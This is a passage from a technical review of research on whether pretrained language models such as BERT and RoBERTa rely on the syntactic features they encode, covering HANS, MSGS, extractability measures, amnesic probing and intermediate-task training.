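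On the HANS questions where the shared-words rule gives the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 28 per cent to 46, 71 and 73 per cent. With 405 pairs, about 0.1 per cent of the training data, BERT got every swapped sentence right, and its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84 per cent. The improvement also extended beyond swapped sentences. The next table shows how often BERT, without added pairs and with 1,215 of them, rejected false conclusions and accepted true ones from sentences of the same type.

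| Construction | False conclusion | False, rejected before | False, rejected after | True, accepted before | True, accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" to "The banker called the tourists" | 33 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" to "The doctors saw the manager" | 41 | 89 | 100 | 86 |
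| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" to "The presidents saw the tourists" | 45 | 81 | 83 | 66 |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers" | 1 | 13 | 100 | 67 |

BERT also became more likely to answer "no" in general, so the rise in rejected conclusions overstates what it learned. Averaging accuracy on "yes" and "no" questions corrects for this. Average accuracy rose from 66 to 86 per cent on relative clauses, from about 71 to 88 on prepositional phrases, and from 64 to about 74 on conjunctions. BERT therefore improved on constructions that the added pairs did not contain. On passives, the average fell from about 50 to 40, so BERT had learned only to reject more of them. Over the whole of HANS, accuracy rose from 57 to 62 per cent.

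The content of the added pairs mattered. Pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not reliably help. Adding passive sentences helped less than swapping subject and object, even on the passive questions in HANS.

Min and colleagues concluded that the Missed Connection Hypothesis holds for several constructions, and that BERT may lack strong representations of the passive. The first conclusion supports the objection from probing on one point, because a few hundred pairs could hardly have taught BERT what a relative clause is. But those pairs did teach it to do something it hadn't done before. This result also weakens Chang and Lu's inference that 2,000 intermediate examples are too few to teach much, since a few hundred can be enough to change which of its skills a model applies.

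Giving inference models more syntactic information had a smaller effect. *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser* (2019) reports that adding a parser's internal vectors to four models raised their overall HANS accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

Examples can also have this effect without any further training. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with 530 billion weights that scored 51.6 per cent on HANS, close to guessing, when it saw only the question. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised its score to 60.0 per cent, and adding more raised it to 73.2. Its weights did not change, so whatever it used to answer better was already in them. GPT-2 stayed at chance however many examples it saw.

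### Encoded long before preferred

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied when in pretraining a model becomes inclined to use grammar, which HANS does not show. They used training data that fits both a linguistic rule, such as the main verb being in the "-ing" form, and a rule about the surface of the text, such as the sentence containing "the".

A simplified version of one task has the training sentences "The cats who eat mice are purring", labeled 1, and "Cats who are eating mice purr", labeled 0. Both the linguistic rule and the surface rule fit these labels. The rules disagree on the test sentences, so the model's answers show which rule it adopted. The linguistic rule labels "Cats who eat mice are purring" 1 and the surface rule labels it 0, while "The cats who are eating mice purr" gets the opposite labels.

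Warstadt and colleagues paired four linguistic features with five surface features, which gave 20 ambiguous tasks, and called the collection MSGS. They scored each model with the linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between its answers and the linguistic labels:

LBS = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and TN count the correct 1s and 0s, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. If a model gets the same share a of the 1s and of the 0s right, the score is 2a − 1. A model that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1, one that always follows the surface rule scores −1, and one that guesses scores 0.

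The researchers pretrained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the published 12-layer RoBERTa, which they estimate had seen about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned every model on each ambiguous task and on nine control tasks, in which only one feature varied and determined the labels. The controls tested whether a model could learn the feature at all, and the researchers excluded results where it could not.

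Most models did almost perfectly on the controls, including those with little pretraining. Models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on only two linguistic features, the presence of an adjective and a construction like "Sue is eager to sleep".

On the ambiguous tasks, every model pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer followed the surface rules overall. Only the published RoBERTa followed the linguistic rules with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface rules. When the presence of the word "the" matched the labels perfectly, it usually still classified sentences by an abstract feature such as the form of the main verb. Models of all sizes relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case, and hardly at all on its length.

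The researchers then replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent of the training examples with ones that fit only the linguistic rule. These are their findings on when models began to switch:

| Pretraining | Share of disambiguating examples at which the linguistic rule begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | never, up to 1% |
| 10 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
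| 1 billion words | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | already switching with none |

On a task that pitted irregular past-tense verbs against title case, the published RoBERTa needed only ten such sentences in a training set of 10,000. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100, or one per cent of the set.

Warstadt and colleagues concluded that pretraining mainly teaches a model which features matter, and that this takes far more text than learning to represent them. Some of the trend may come from network size, since they allowed smaller networks for the smaller datasets. The controls also fine-tune the whole model, so passing one means that the model can readily learn to detect the feature, which is a looser standard than a frozen probe. Even so, the experiment separates having a feature from relying on it, which the objection from probing does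 not. A model can have a feature and still need more evidence before relying on it, and that evidence can come from pretraining or from labelled examples.

### Ease of extraction against evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict when a fine-tuned model will use the right feature. They call the feature that determines the label the target feature, t, and the misleading one the spurious feature, s. In their experiments the two go together in most of the training data, and the only evidence against s comes from examples that have s without t. The share of such examples is

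s-only rate = (number of examples with s but not t) / (number of training examples).

Counting only the 261 pairs that break the shared-words rule, MNLI has a rate of about 0.07 per cent.

They also measure how much easier the target feature t is to extract than s. They compute each feature's description length with Voita and Titov's online code and take the ratio MDL(s) / MDL(t), which is above 1 when t is easier to extract. They expected models with a higher ratio to need fewer counterexamples.

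Two artificial tasks show the idea at its extremes. In both, a small recurrent network without pretraining classifies sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature s is that the sequence contains a 2. In the easy task, the target feature t is that the sequence contains a 1. Encoding the labels takes about 360 bits for s and 290 for t, a ratio of about 1.26. The network made no errors once 0.1 per cent of the 200,000 training examples contradicted s. In the hard task, t is that the first number equals the last. Encoding the labels takes about 370 bits for s and 398,000 for t, a ratio of about 0.001. The network continued to make errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted s.

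The language experiments used 20 datasets in which models judge whether a sentence is grammatical. In one, the target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, while "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the spurious one. For each dataset, the experiments measured the lowest s-only rate (the share of training examples with only the spurious feature) at which a fine-tuned model reached an F1 above 99. The rank correlation between this rate and the extractability ratio was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. So models tended to need fewer s-only examples when the target feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. For some pairs in which the target feature was the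 easier one, the models adopted it without any s-only examples.

Their measure is not a standard probe of the pretrained model, because they updated all the model's weights while training the classifier on each feature. It instead tracks how quickly fine-tuning picks up the feature. With either kind of probe, a high score can hide whether the model uses the feature. BERT solved each of the 20 target tasks on its own, so all 20 target features were available to it, but whether it used them depended on the training data and on what other features were available.

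An intermediate task could therefore change what a model does on its target task in two ways. It could make the useful feature easier to extract, or its counterexamples could turn the model away from a shortcut before it trains on the target. How easily a feature can be extracted after training is a poor guide to which has happened, as Mendelson and Belinkov found with shared words.

The same pattern appears in models trained with rewards. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt included a rating out of ten, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text if the rating was above six and negative text otherwise. The spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. The researchers varied the features and measured the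 ratio of description lengths as Lovering and colleagues had.

With no counterexamples in training, GPT-2 earned higher rewards on prompts that separated the two features when the target feature was relatively easy to extract. For three tasks of increasing difficulty, it needed counterexamples in 1, 5 and 50 per cent of the training prompts before it did well on prompts that had only the spurious feature. On the hardest task, with 50 per cent counterexamples, it seems to have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. The results show that the bias is not limited to training on labelled examples, but its size in current systems is unknown because Cruz and colleagues studied one pair of features at a time, used small models and left out runs that had failed to learn.

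### Removing a property from the vectors

A direct way to find out whether a model uses a property is to delete it and see what breaks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the 12-layer BERT and its pretraining task, predicting words. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, for instance the part of speech, from BERT's top-layer vectors. The probe has one direction in the vector space for each label.
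2. They removed those directions. If w is a direction of length one and h is a vector, the cleaned vector is h′ = h − (w · h)w, and since w · h′ = 0, the probe can no longer read anything along w.
3. They trained a new probe on the cleaned vectors and removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.
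4. They passed the cleaned vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and counted how many words it still got right.

Deleting any part of a vector could hurt BERT's performance, so the experiment included a control that deleted the same number of random directions. If the control did as much damage, the experiment would give no evidence that BERT used the property.

In the table, BERT sees the word it has to predict and gets 94 per cent right with its vectors intact.

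| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
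| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes can identify where phrases begin and end with accuracy well above chance, but removing this information did not harm BERT's word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information harmed it a lot. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy had almost no rank correlation with how much BERT depended on the property. Six properties is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a good probe score need not mean that later parts of the network use the information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundary information in an earlier layer.

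The results for dependencies are less solid. Removing dependency labels meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, leaving only 30, and removing random directions as a control lowered accuracy nearly as much. When the word was hidden, as in pretraining, both removals gave the same accuracy, 4.7 per cent.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and compared INLP with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector of the words with that label and the average of all the others. It removed 41, 45 and 12 directions in the three experiments, while their INLP runs removed 779, 765 and 240. LEACE also works in one step, and provably removes everything a linear probe could read about the property.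 The figures are the percentage of words BERT got right, with the random control in brackets.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

INLP failed the control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. Both newer methods passed it for all three. BERT does seem to use this grammar, but much less than the first study implied. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment. Among coarse parts of speech, mean projection did most of its damage to function words. Accuracy on words like "the" dropped from 88 to 21 per cent, while accuracy on verbs did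 not change.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the tests of phrase boundaries. This gap matters less than it might because INLP's fault is that it removes too much information, and it still did no harm in those tests.

These experiments cover only the task BERT was pretrained on, so they don't show what a model uses after fine-tuning on RTE. To find out, someone could run them on two models fine-tuned on RTE, one of which was trained on MNLI first. If removing semantic roles hurt the MNLI-trained model more, the intermediate task would have made it rely on them more.

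### Whether an extra task can supply the preference

The fourth premise of the objection from probing is that training cannot give a model a skill it already has. If having a skill means encoding it, the experiments on HANS and MSGS don't contradict this premise. They show that labelled training can make a model apply a skill it had encoded but wasn't using, which is compatible with the objection.

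Whether intermediate tasks create this preference is a separate question. Min and colleagues and Warstadt and colleagues put the decisive examples in the training data for the target task itself. An intermediate task would have to create the preference in one round of training, and the preference would have to remain intact after the next.

Tu and colleagues come closer, because they trained models on MNLI together with other tasks, namely SNLI, QQP and PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words. The 12-layer BERT's score on HANS rose from 62.5 to 68.2 per cent. RoBERTa did not improve, perhaps because it could already learn enough from the counterexamples in MNLI. Its score went from 74.1 to 72.8 per cent for the 12-layer model and from 77.1 to 75.7 per cent for the 24-layer one.

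They then looked for the source of the benefit, using QQP as the main task and the hard PAWS questions based on it as the test. Extra tasks raised BERT's score from 36.1 to 45.9. Deleting 228 non-paraphrase pairs with identical words from QQP lowered the score to 38.2, erasing almost all of the gain. Deleting the corresponding pairs from MNLI, now the extra task, lowered the score from 45.9 only to 44.3, about as much as deleting random pairs did. The extra tasks had therefore helped BERT learn from the few counterexamples in the main task, rather than directly teaching it to distrust shared words. But the model trained on all the tasks at once, which avoids the risk that training on a second task undoes what the model learned from the first.

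*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) did use two stages. It reports that further fine-tuning BERT on the MNLI examples that were hard for simpler models to learn improved its accuracy on HANS, but slightly lowered it on MNLI. Min and colleagues put the best version's HANS accuracy at 74 per cent, compared with 57 for ordinary BERT. This shows that a later stage can change which features a model relies on, but both stages taught the same task and the model was tested straight after the second.

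Glavaš and Vulić came closest to testing a true intermediate task when they trained BERT and RoBERTa on parsing before MNLI. BERT's score on HANS then rose by a few points, and RoBERTa's fell by about as much. BERT's score on HANS can vary by many points between runs that differ only in their random starting values, so neither change is good evidence that parsing made a model rely more or less on grammar.

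No published study seems to have shown clearly that an intermediate task makes a model use a skill it already encodes. Lovering and colleagues found only a correlation between how easily a model can extract a feature and whether it uses that feature. To test the link, they suggested using intermediate-task training to make a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning on the target task. Parsing is a natural candidate, because it raised BERT's probe score on constituents in Merchant and colleagues' study. Researchers would need to measure the ratio of description lengths before and after training on parsing, then fine-tune both versions of the model on the same ambiguous data. If the version trained on parsing needed fewer counterexamples to adopt the grammatical rule, over enough runs to rule out chance, the intermediate task would have given the model its preference for that rule.
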